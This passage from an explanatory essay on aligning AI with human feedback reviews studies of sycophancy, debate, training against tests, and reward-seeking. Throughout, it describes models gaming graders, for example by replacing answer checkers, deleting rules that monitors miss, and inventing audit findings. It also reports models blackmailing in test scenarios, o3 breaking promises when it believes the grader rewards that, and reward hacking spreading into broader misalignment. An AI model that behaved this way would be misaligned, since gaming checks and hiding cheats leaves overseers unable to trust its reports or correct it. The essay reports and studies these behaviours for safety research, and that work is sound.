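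The newest study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), suggests that ordinary assistants already flatter about as much as people want. It tested GPT-5.4-mini with four sets of instructions, from putting accuracy first to agreeing with almost everything. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right at the end 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%. Two hundred people then each discussed political questions with one of the four versions. They trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default (3.73 versus 4.26 on a five-point scale) and found it less respectful and less satisfying. They rated the two flattering versions no higher than the default.

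Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. Their instructions changed the assistant's warmth as well as its honesty, so people may have objected to its manner rather than its disagreement. Whatever the reason for the low scores, a developer who trained on these ratings would have moved the model away from the most accurate version. Users' ratings have had this effect in practice, most famously in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for being too flattering. Yet in an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, people named truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI.

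### What preferences leave out

People can want the truth and still reward flattery without misjudging the answer in front of them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target even when judges are careful. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons as each situation requires, so a record of choices leaves out much of what someone cares about.

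Some preferences are incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they would be at severe risk of poverty and a country where they would have material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to rank the two options, yet not be indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, adding a small gift of money to one option would decide the choice, but it probably wouldn't.

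A reward model gives every option a single number, so it can't represent a person who is torn between two options and stays torn when one of them improves slightly. Suppose a person choosing between a democratic country and a secure one picks each half the time, so both get the same score. The same person picks the democratic country with a small gift over the democratic country without it 95% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gift is worth about 3 points. The reward model therefore predicts that the person would also pick the democratic country with the gift over the secure country 95% of the time, although they are still as torn as before.

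Preferences also change as people learn, reflect, get used to what is available and sometimes set out to acquire new tastes. When someone changes their mind because they learned a fact, developers can reasonably aim for what that person would want if well informed. But when someone's values change, neither their old nor their new preferences are better informed, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no neutral way to choose between them.

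This matters more when the assistant can change what its user wants. A system that optimizes its total reward across many requests has an incentive to steer its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy. It could satisfy every preference the user ends up with and still have harmed them.

People's preferences also conflict, and RLHF usually pools them. If seven of ten raters prefer a joke and three prefer a blander reply because they find the joke demeaning, the reward model learns that the joke wins 70% of the time and scores it about 0.85 points higher. Training on that score pushes the model towards the joke for everybody. The comparisons don't record that the three raters cared much more than the seven, or that the joke was about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people whom an output could harm.

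More data of the same kind would not solve these problems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that no one can distinguish a person's values from their mistakes by looking only at their choices. The same behaviour could come from someone who pursues a goal clumsily or from someone who systematically acts against their own preferences. To tell them apart, developers have to assume something about how people make mistakes, for instance that they make sensible use of limited time and attention.

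The critique has limits, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept. For narrow tasks such as planning a trip or checking mathematics homework, people readily trade one consideration off against another, so a single score does little harm. They also note that raters in RLHF seldom report what they personally want and mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. Their ratings are therefore evidence about a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose making this explicit and training a general assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects would negotiate. That would deal with some of the flattery, since a good assistant tells people when they are wrong. But somebody still has to judge whether an answer meets the standard, and can make all the errors that Wen and Lang describe.

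### Is agreement about disasters enough?

Defenders of feedback can accept most of this and still reply, as they did to Wentworth, that people reliably reject disasters they understand. If feedback only has to rule out the worst outcomes, it matters much less that people's preferences are incomplete and conflicting.

The reply is weaker for decisions that risk a disaster than for the disaster itself. People who agree that a catastrophe would be terrible may still disagree about whether to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of one in exchange for a new medicine. The reply also depends on how well people can judge work they don't fully understand.

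### Debate and AI-written critiques

Scalable oversight is the name for methods, often using AI assistance, that help people judge such work. One such method is debate, and a typical experiment runs as follows:

1. Two copies of a model read a text that the judge can't see, and each defends one of two opposing answers.
2. Each writes an argument and may quote the text. A program marks the quotations that really appear in it.
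3. Each reads the other's argument and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge picks an answer. If the debaters are in training, the winner gets the reward.

Debate should help because the opponent has a reason to point out what the judge would miss. In Wen's experiment, the trained model invented statistics to defend a wrong answer about open-access journals, and the judge found the statistics convincing. An opponent could have pointed out that the passage contained no such figures.

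*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection as Wen. Human judges who couldn't see the story picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. Language models acting as judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, the opposite of what Wen found with a single, unopposed argument.

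These judges lacked a text that the debaters had, and a short quotation could often settle the matter. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate helped in such cases but gave mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters and was merely less able. Wentworth's medieval lord is closer to the second case, since he has nothing to look up. Debate also doesn't help much if the dishonest side can make an argument so long that its opponent knows something is wrong but can't say where.

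AI-written critiques are a simpler method, in which one model does the work, another lists the faults in that work and their locations, and a person checks each point before giving a score. Checking a suspected bug on line 40 is much easier than searching 400 lines for one. Developers can train the critic by rewarding it for faults that people confirm. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny, Leike and colleagues found that critics caught more bugs than human reviewers did. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with a critic did so less often than the critic alone.

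A critique doesn't help the judge find faults it leaves out. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested this kind of assistance on errors subtle enough to mislead people, the errors that matter most here.

### How far a little expert feedback goes

Sometimes experts can judge a model's work well but can't judge enough of it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tests how well models can be trained with a limited number of expert judgements. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research. A stronger Claude model acted as the expert and gave each piece of work a written assessment and a score.

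Ye and Benton first trained directly on around 100,000 of the expert's scores. This raised the scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans, which they took as the most that training could achieve. They then had a model as strong as the one being trained do the grading, without the expert's help. This achieved 8% of the possible gain for stories and 39% for plans before the expert's scores began to fall.

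The team then had the weaker grader do the routine scoring and, at intervals, used the expert's assessments of a fresh sample to improve it. Putting the expert's advice into the grader's instructions recovered at most about 35% of the gain and, for plans, worked no better than using no advice. Training the grader on the expert's written assessments worked much better. For stories, it recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements and all of it with 3 times fewer. For plans, it recovered all of the gain with 10 times fewer.

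A grader that learned only from the expert's numerical scores was overoptimised within 200 training steps of each update, while one that learned only from the written comments did as well as one that saw both. The grader apparently learns more about how to judge the next story from a reason than from a number, which supports using richer feedback than the usual choice between two answers.

These results are encouraging about how much expert time is needed, but even the less demanding versions used thousands of expert judgements, which would take a human expert thousands of hours if each took an hour. The experiment also counted the expert as right by definition, so it measured how well a weaker grader can imitate a good judge and can't show what happens when the judge is wrong. The expert was a language model more capable than the one being trained, whereas oversight is hardest when the model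 being trained is more capable than its overseer.

### Where judging is easier than doing

Judging a result is easier than producing it when the result is easy to see and a fault is obvious once someone points it out. This is true of a backflip or a summary of a short post. A program can check a proof written in a formal language in minutes, even if the proof took years to find, but a person still has to make sure that it proves the intended statement.

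Rare faults are much harder to detect. If a program fails on one input in 1,000, three randomly chosen tests will miss the fault 99.7% of the time, and a tester would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding it. Wen's students typically wrote only a few. Reading the code would be a better check, but only if the code is readable, and training against simple tests did not reward readability.

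Work whose value appears only later is also hard to judge, because the judge has to predict the outcome. Cheng's participants rated advice about a quarrel minutes after receiving it, before anyone could know whether the friendship would survive. Ye and Benton's expert scored research plans that nobody had carried out. In both cases, a comforting answer or a plausible plan can score well even if the outcome is bad.

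How well people judge answers also depends on how much time they have. The correct answers in Wen's question task came from groups of three to five people who read the passages without a time limit, so people could judge these answers well, but not in three minutes. For tasks like this, better oversight mainly means collecting more careful judgements and using them well, as Ye and Benton's method does. This approach can't supply a sound judgement on work that no expert can assess.

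## Whether a measure stays informative once a model is trained on it

Developers who train a model on a good signal may then be unable to use that signal to tell how well the training worked. For example, training on a test makes a model more likely to pass it, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model has lost the fault the test is meant to detect or has learned to pass with the fault intact.

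### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden flaw, such as a willingness to deceive users when it won't get caught. A test passes 20% of flawed models and 95% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are flawed, and 20 of those pass. Of the 900 sound models, 855 pass. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 875 chance of being flawed, or 2.3%. In general, if $p$ is the share of models with the flaw, and $f$ and $s$ are the shares of flawed and sound models that pass, then

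$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p f}{p f + (1-p)\, s}$$

Now suppose the developers train all 1,000 models on the test, and the flawed ones learn to pass 95% of the time without losing the flaw. Then 95 flawed models and 855 sound ones pass, so a model that passes has a 10% chance of being flawed, the same as before any test. The results still look better, because 95% of all models now pass instead of 87.5%.

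Training may also fix some of the flawed models. If it fixes half of them and the rest learn to pass 95% of the time, a model that passes still has a 5% chance of being flawed. Training has halved the number of flawed models, which testing alone could not have done, but the chance that a passing model is flawed is more than twice what it was before. Training would have to fix about 77% of the flawed models here for a pass to be as strong evidence as it was when nobody trained on the test. Training can also make a score misleading rather than just less informative, as in Gao's experiments on overoptimisation.

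Developers can make a test less informative without training on it, because they usually respond to a failure by changing something and testing again. If each new version has an independent 10% chance of the flaw, a version that passes still has a 2.3% chance of being flawed, however many attempts it took. But the flaw may come from something all the versions share, such as their training data. In that case, each attempt gives a flawed model another 20% chance of passing by luck. After up to five attempts, 67% of flawed models will have passed at least once, and a model that passes has about a 7% chance of being flawed.

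The 20% figure is hard to measure because developers don't know which of their models are flawed. They can estimate it with the deliberately flawed models that Hubinger recommends, but they would have to measure it again after training on the test.

### Training on scenarios that resemble the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran into this problem when it tried to stop its models from blackmailing people. The main test put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time.

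The team first trained the model on scenarios similar to those in the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Another language model filtered the responses, leaving about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these reduced the misalignment rate only to 15%, even though every transcript showed an assistant turning down a very similar temptation. Filtering with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse, probably because that model was bad at evaluating such situations.

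Better responses made a large difference. The team gave the assistant extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception. With these instructions, the assistant tended to explain its ethical reasons instead of just ignoring the opportunity to misbehave. The team removed the instructions from the transcripts before training on them. This training reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

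Training on scenarios that resemble this test nearly eliminated misalignment on the test but did not reduce it on held-out automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such methods "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general".

The models probably did become less likely to blackmail people in scenarios of this kind, but the test no longer indicated how they would behave elsewhere. That matters little if the fault is narrow, and the team considers direct training sensible for, say, a single known trick that gets round a model's safeguards. It regards blackmail, though, as a symptom of a broader problem.

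Leike presents evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost stopped blackmailing people. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios that resembled the blackmail test, and it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Its low blackmail rate is therefore weak evidence of general good behaviour. The same result from Opus 4.5 is better evidence, because Anthropic did not train that model on these scenarios.

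The team had more success with training data that looked quite different from the test. In these conversations, a user asks for advice about a dilemma. In one, the person responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity asks whether to let automated defences act more often without human approval. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. Training on 3 million tokens of this data matched the best result from scenarios that resembled the test, which had required about 28 times as much data. The model also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Without the rewriting step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

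In another experiment, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

Developers can therefore sometimes improve a model's behaviour on a test without training on anything like it, which leaves the test more informative. It is unclear how much of the advantage came from the difference in subject, since the advice data also had more carefully rewritten answers. The blackmail scenarios were also not strictly held out, because the team compared many datasets by the scores they produced on those scenarios. But choosing between datasets optimizes for a test much less than training on it does, and the better result on the broader assessment suggests that the gain was real.

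### Optimising a benchmark can still work

A measure can stay informative even when training methods are chosen to improve it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that would raise a model's scores on several public safety benchmarks at once. They worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods also reduced these failures on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations with an automated auditor, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

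Using several benchmarks at once probably helped, because a trick that raises one score may not raise the others. Researchers already knew how to measure these failures, so the result is encouraging about known faults but is little evidence about faults that have no benchmark.

Leike's case relies on automated auditors, but they too can learn to game a measure. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models. When they rewarded it for concerning findings, it learned to manufacture them. They then planted hidden behaviours in the models it investigated and rewarded it for identifying them, but it learned to announce conclusions it hadn't established.

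Training worked better with a different reward, based on a judge's comparison of two investigations of the same model. Half of the training used models with nothing to find. The trained auditor, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms. Rosu and Wang could check its findings because they had planted the behaviours themselves, but people who use an auditor usually don't know in advance what it should find.

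### When the test asks the same kind of question

A test with new questions and new judges can still share a bias with the training signal. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) gives an early example, in which the bias comes from the format of the feedback. Some raters scored single answers from 1 to 7, while others saw two answers and picked the better one or called a tie. The two formats disagreed on about 60% of pairs, mostly because one produced a tie and the other didn't. They favoured opposite answers in only about 14% of pairs.

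The team then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. People compared the chosen answers with a stronger model's answers. The gains below are in percentage points, relative to answers picked at random.

| How people judged the answers | Gain when picking by ratings | Gain when picking by comparisons |
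|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| By rating them | 5.0 | 4.3 |

A developer who used comparisons for both training and testing would conclude that they work twice as well as ratings, while one who tested with ratings would see almost no difference. GPT-3.5 gave the training feedback and people made the final judgments, so the advantage probably came from the format rather than the tastes of particular judges. The models are now obsolete, but a developer can still make the same mistake by testing with new raters but the same feedback format used in training.

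### Votes on a public leaderboard

On the website Arena, visitors vote on models' answers to whatever they choose to ask, which seems to protect it well against training on the test. But its rankings attract press coverage and influence the industry, so companies have good reason to aim for them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million Arena contests and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site.

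"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To show how much a company could gain by chance from picking the highest score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other companies or teams ranked between them. On this scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes.

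Arena replied that these two scores are within each other's margins of error, which is true. It also pointed out that luck affects a score less over time, because visitors keep voting after a model's release. Arena estimated that testing 50 versions inflates the score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and by less as more votes come in. It planned to mark some scores as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The programmer Simon Willison objected that hiding the scores of unreleased versions also conceals how well a company's models usually score.

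A version that suits the voters' tastes will keep its advantage when new votes are collected. Arena sees it as a benefit to find such versions, since a good benchmark should help companies identify their best models. But it is a benefit only to the extent that voters choose what the developers, or their customers, want.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on Arena data. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data, with none, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with a language model as the judge. The copy with no Arena data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, and the copy with 70% beat it 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, the copy with no Arena data scored 66.5% and the copy with 70% scored 65.9%.

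The team concluded that the gains were specific to Arena. However, a multiple-choice exam would hardly detect better writing or more useful answers, so an unchanged score doesn't show that the gains weren't real. Arena objected that ArenaHard involves no human votes and can't substitute for the site. The team had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's. But a correlation among existing models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of data, which is the same problem the paper raises about Arena.

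### Keeping tests apart from training

The obvious remedy is to hold some tests out of training, but a model can still learn about a test from online descriptions in its pretraining data, which may help it recognise the test later. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published its blackmail study. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes removing such descriptions from the training data of potentially dangerous models.

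Developers can also use several kinds of measure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains the limits of each. In the earlier example, passing two tests with unrelated errors would reduce the chance of a flaw from 2.3% to 0.5%. If the same flawed models passed both tests, the second would add nothing.

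Training a model on one measure may also make another less informative. Developers could check for this by planting a fault in models, training them against one detection method and testing how well other methods still find the fault. If those methods get much worse at finding it, they were less independent of the first method than they seemed.

### Confining what a detected cheat teaches

Using monitors (programs or language models that look for misbehaviour) during training raises the same conflict. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising whatever a monitor flags can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their alternative, GRAFT, uses the monitor without making it part of the reward.

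Before training, GRAFT adds two small sets of new parameters to a model, one to learn the task and one to learn to cheat. The model attempts each task with both sets switched on, and the monitor reads the attempt. Training updates both sets unless the monitor flags a cheat, in which case it updates only the cheating set. The model also practises with only the task set switched on, usually on other tasks where cheating is impossible. After training, the developers delete the cheating set.

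Under this arrangement, a flagged cheat gets the same reward as an unflagged one, so a model gains nothing by hiding its cheating. GRAFT fits the view of Turner, who co-supervised the work, that what matters about a reward is what it changes inside the model.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried GRAFT on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with an arithmetic game. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example to make 24 from 2, 3 and 4. It returned its answer along with a copy of the program that checks answers, and earned full reward if the answer passed that copy. It could therefore cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, deleting the rule that each number may appear only once, or swapping in an easier problem. The monitor caught every replaced check and none of the other cheats.

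With a penalty for flagged cheats, the model stopped replacing the check but deleted the rule about 26% of the time. A developer relying on the monitor would have thought the problem was solved. With GRAFT, the model replaced the check on up to 38% of attempts during training, but it rarely cheated by any method after the researchers deleted the cheating set. On a version of the game that didn't allow cheating, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers updated both sets on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

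GRAFT stopped even the cheats that the monitor could not detect. In this game, that was probably because the model already earned full marks with the crude cheat and had little to gain from discovering subtler ones. That explanation doesn't account for all the experiments, and the researchers are unsure what else contributes.

They also trained Qwen3-32B on records of programming work, half of which involved cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating records were labeled. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while a model trained only on honest records cheated about 30% of the time. Without that instruction, most methods produced little cheating and the comparison was inconclusive. The team trained only one model with each method.

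Ward and colleagues report several limitations. Models trained with GRAFT often learned the intended task less well than models trained with a penalty, possibly because some useful skills ended up in the parameters that the developers delete. If the model cheats on every attempt, there is no honest work to reinforce. The method also fails if what the model learns from detected cheats has little in common with what it learns from undetected ones. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules with known blind spots, and the researchers chose tasks on which penalties would fail. The experiments therefore show that GRAFT can work where penalties don't, but not how often developers face that situation.

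### Telling the model how good the judge is

Another approach is to train on poor feedback but tell the model about the feedback's faults. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), each training prompt describes whoever will judge the answer. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better judge than any in the training prompts. The hope is that the model will have learned how its answers should depend on the judge and will extend that pattern to the better one.

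In one experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had to say whether a user's answer to a simple sum was right. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the judge was, so the two responses earned the same on average. Models that didn't know how suggestible the judge was agreed with 47.9% of wrong answers. Models that were told this during training, and then told that the judge was not suggestible at all, agreed with 21.6%. That figure is an average over nine training runs, and the method worked in only six of them.

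The other experiment trained a Llama model on politically slanted answers. When the training prompts named the slant and later prompts asked for an unbiased answer, 64.8% of answers were even-handed, compared with 49.8% after ordinary training on the same data. The original model, before this training, did better than both, at 82.0%, although it refused to answer more often.

Randomly shuffled descriptions gave no benefit in either experiment, so the method requires developers to know how each judge errs. Harris and colleagues present the experiments as a first demonstration, and arithmetic with a known bias is much easier to label than the judgements of a rater with an unknown bias toward confident prose.

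### The price of withholding a good signal

Every test that developers reserve is a signal that could have improved the model. Suppose they have two tests, each of which passes 20% of flawed models and 95% of sound ones, with unrelated errors. Suppose also that training on either test cures half of the remaining flawed models and teaches the others to pass that test as often as sound ones do. Starting again from 1,000 models of which 100 are flawed, the developers face this choice:

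| Use of the two tests | Flawed models before testing | Models that fail a test | Chance of a flaw after passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve both | 100 | 184 | 0.5% |
| Train on one, reserve the other | 50 | 133 | 1.1% |
| Train on both | 25 | 98 | 2.5% |

Reserving both tests gives the most trustworthy result, but only if the developers refuse to release models that fail. If they release every model, a tenth of the released models will be flawed, four times as many as if they had trained on both tests. A company with one expensive model and a deadline may be tempted to release it even if it fails. Training on one test and reserving the other is a reasonable compromise, as long as training on the first doesn't also teach flawed models to pass the second. If it does, the 1.1% in the table rises to 5%.

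The choice also depends on what kind of signal developers reserve. If they collect 100,000 comparisons from the same raters, keeping a tenth for testing barely reduces the possible gain, which by Aouad's formula rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. But the reserved comparisons contain the same mistakes as the rest, so developers can use them to detect only whether the model has learned the quirks of particular examples. Reserving a different kind of judge, such as the few experts who can spot a subtle flaw, gives a much better check, but training suffers more because the model gets no training on the faults that only those experts can see.

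## Whether models learn the task or learn the grader

A model may still recognise a test that was kept out of its training. If it has learned to work out what graders want, it could pass without sharing its developers' aims. The optimists' third premise is that training on good judgements instils the intended objective instead. Turner doubts that ordinary training produces a model that pursues its grader's approval, but Kumar replies that successful training will produce one. Researchers can now test this by observing what a model does when its grader and its user want different things.

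### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* is a 2026 paper by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader could be a reward model in training, a marking program in a test or a monitor that watches a released model. Reward-seeking and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task in the intended way, can each occur without the other.

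For example, a programmer can mark a test so that Python's testing software skips it. If training has often rewarded a model for marking difficult tests this way, the model may do so out of habit, even in a project where nobody runs the tests. This is reward hacking without reward-seeking. Now suppose a user asks another model for a program that removes duplicates from a list. The model writes code that handles empty lists correctly, but only because it predicts that the grader will try one. This isn't reward hacking, because the user gets a good program, but the model is still reward-seeking, and no test of the program would reveal that.

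It is easiest to see whether a model is trying to satisfy the user or the grader when the two call for different answers. In one test by Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of metadata about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. The researchers picked this transcript because it was so clear, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens.

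Højmark and colleagues ask whether a model would have acted differently if it had held other beliefs about the grader. Counting how often the model mentions graders in its written reasoning would be a poor measure of reward-seeking. On tests designed to bring it out, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions came without any mention of a grader. A model can also discuss its grader at length and then ignore it.

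The definition covers models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to their goals. The measurement doesn't distinguish between them. The difference matters because a model with a further purpose has no reason to please graders who can no longer affect it.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Describing the grader in the prompt is the obvious way to change a model's beliefs about its grader, but capable models may suspect that they are being tested. GPT-5.5 recognised one such prompt as a test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. In another transcript, a model chose the users' style because it thought graders would reward it for siding with users. Anyone who only counted such choices would have classified both models as loyal to their users.

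Højmark and colleagues instead changed the models' beliefs through further training:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority, such as users, prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer longer loops that do the same job.
2. A language model turned each authority's side of the description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, style guides and academic papers.
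3. The team trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents in which the two authorities had swapped preferences.
4. Both copies did the same programming tasks, and the team counted how often each used list comprehensions.

The documents described only what the authorities wanted and never how AI models responded, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

If $R$ is the share of programs with some feature $f$, and $\neg f$ is the opposite feature, the measure is

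$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want } \neg f) - R(\text{grader wants } \neg f,\ \text{users want } f)$$

Suppose a model uses list comprehensions in 70% of programs when it believes the grader wants them and in 40% when it believes users do. The grader gap is then 30 percentage points. A model that ignored both would have a gap of zero, and one that favored users' preferences would have a negative gap. A general liking for list comprehensions raises both rates, so it largely cancels out. But a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the team compared log-odds, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, which have no upper or lower limit, when averaging over different features. The log-odds gap here is about 1.25.

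The team needed two opposing authorities because an earlier version of the experiment, with only one, had failed. There, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law favoured list comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law and started using list comprehensions. A model trained to please its users could similarly infer that they want whatever the grader rewards, unless it has learned that they want the opposite.

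### What happened over o3's training

The main experiment used four versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The team tested three choices of coding style with no right answer: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and code that handles errors or code that stops when it meets one. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. The team trained a separate copy for each combination of authority pair, style and direction, making 36 copies of each version, and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks.

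On average, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly than the early one, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents or more obedient to authority in general. The shift toward the grader was clearest on short Python problems and on a task with a promise. It was smaller and less certain on realistic programming exercises and on tasks with a moral dilemma, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why.

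Kumar's rejoinder predicts this result. But quotation marks are trivial, so the team also taught the early and late versions that the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could finish its programming task only by using the tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

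| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke promises about as often before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do this. Its behaviour changed because it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A grader that rewards honesty can apparently make such a model honest, which is encouraging. But the model was following the grader against the leadership's wishes in this case too, and it might stop being honest once it believed that nobody was grading it.

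Both sets of documents made the early version break promises much less often, perhaps because all of them drew attention to honesty. In another test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Again, beliefs about the grader made little difference to the early version and a large difference to the late one.

### Checking the measurement

Højmark and colleagues first tested their method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The team attributes this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training to please users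 had worked least well. That is plausible, but the most important check is whether the method can tell a model trained to please users from one trained to please the grader, and it has not passed that check on most of the tasks.

A more independent check came from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained and that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. For list comprehensions on short Python problems, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. This smaller increase fits Redwood's earlier impression that Kimi had learned the cheating less thoroughly. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning one way to cheat had apparently made the models more responsive to graders in general.

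These results don't show how strongly reward-seeking the released o3 was, because OpenAI gave it safety training that the tested versions lacked. That training could have weakened the tendency, or it could have taught the model that graders reward honesty without changing its reasons for being honest. The 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b suggest that released models can favour the grader, but only over how to write short programs. The o3 results also come from a single training run, and the method measures a copy of the model trained on millions of words of fiction about its grader.

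*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by the LessWrong user vigji, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different from o3's to produce it. The method may also have failed, since Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable results and warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret. The need for so much adjustment is also a reason for some caution about positive results, although the comparison between versions of o3 is less affected because the team used the same documents throughout.

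Evidence from other models' internal activity doesn't depend on invented documents. Højmark and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's report on the model's capabilities and safety. Researchers found that its internal activity differed between tasks that were easy and hard to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When they suppressed its internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Fable 5 represents its grader and uses that representation to score well, unlike the CoinRun agents, which apparently had no internal representation of the coin.

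### How cheating spread to other behaviour

Training can also change a model's character without making it pursue reward. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported a case of this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They took a pretrained model and taught it about several ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that the tests had passed. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that were vulnerable to these tricks and came from Anthropic's own training.

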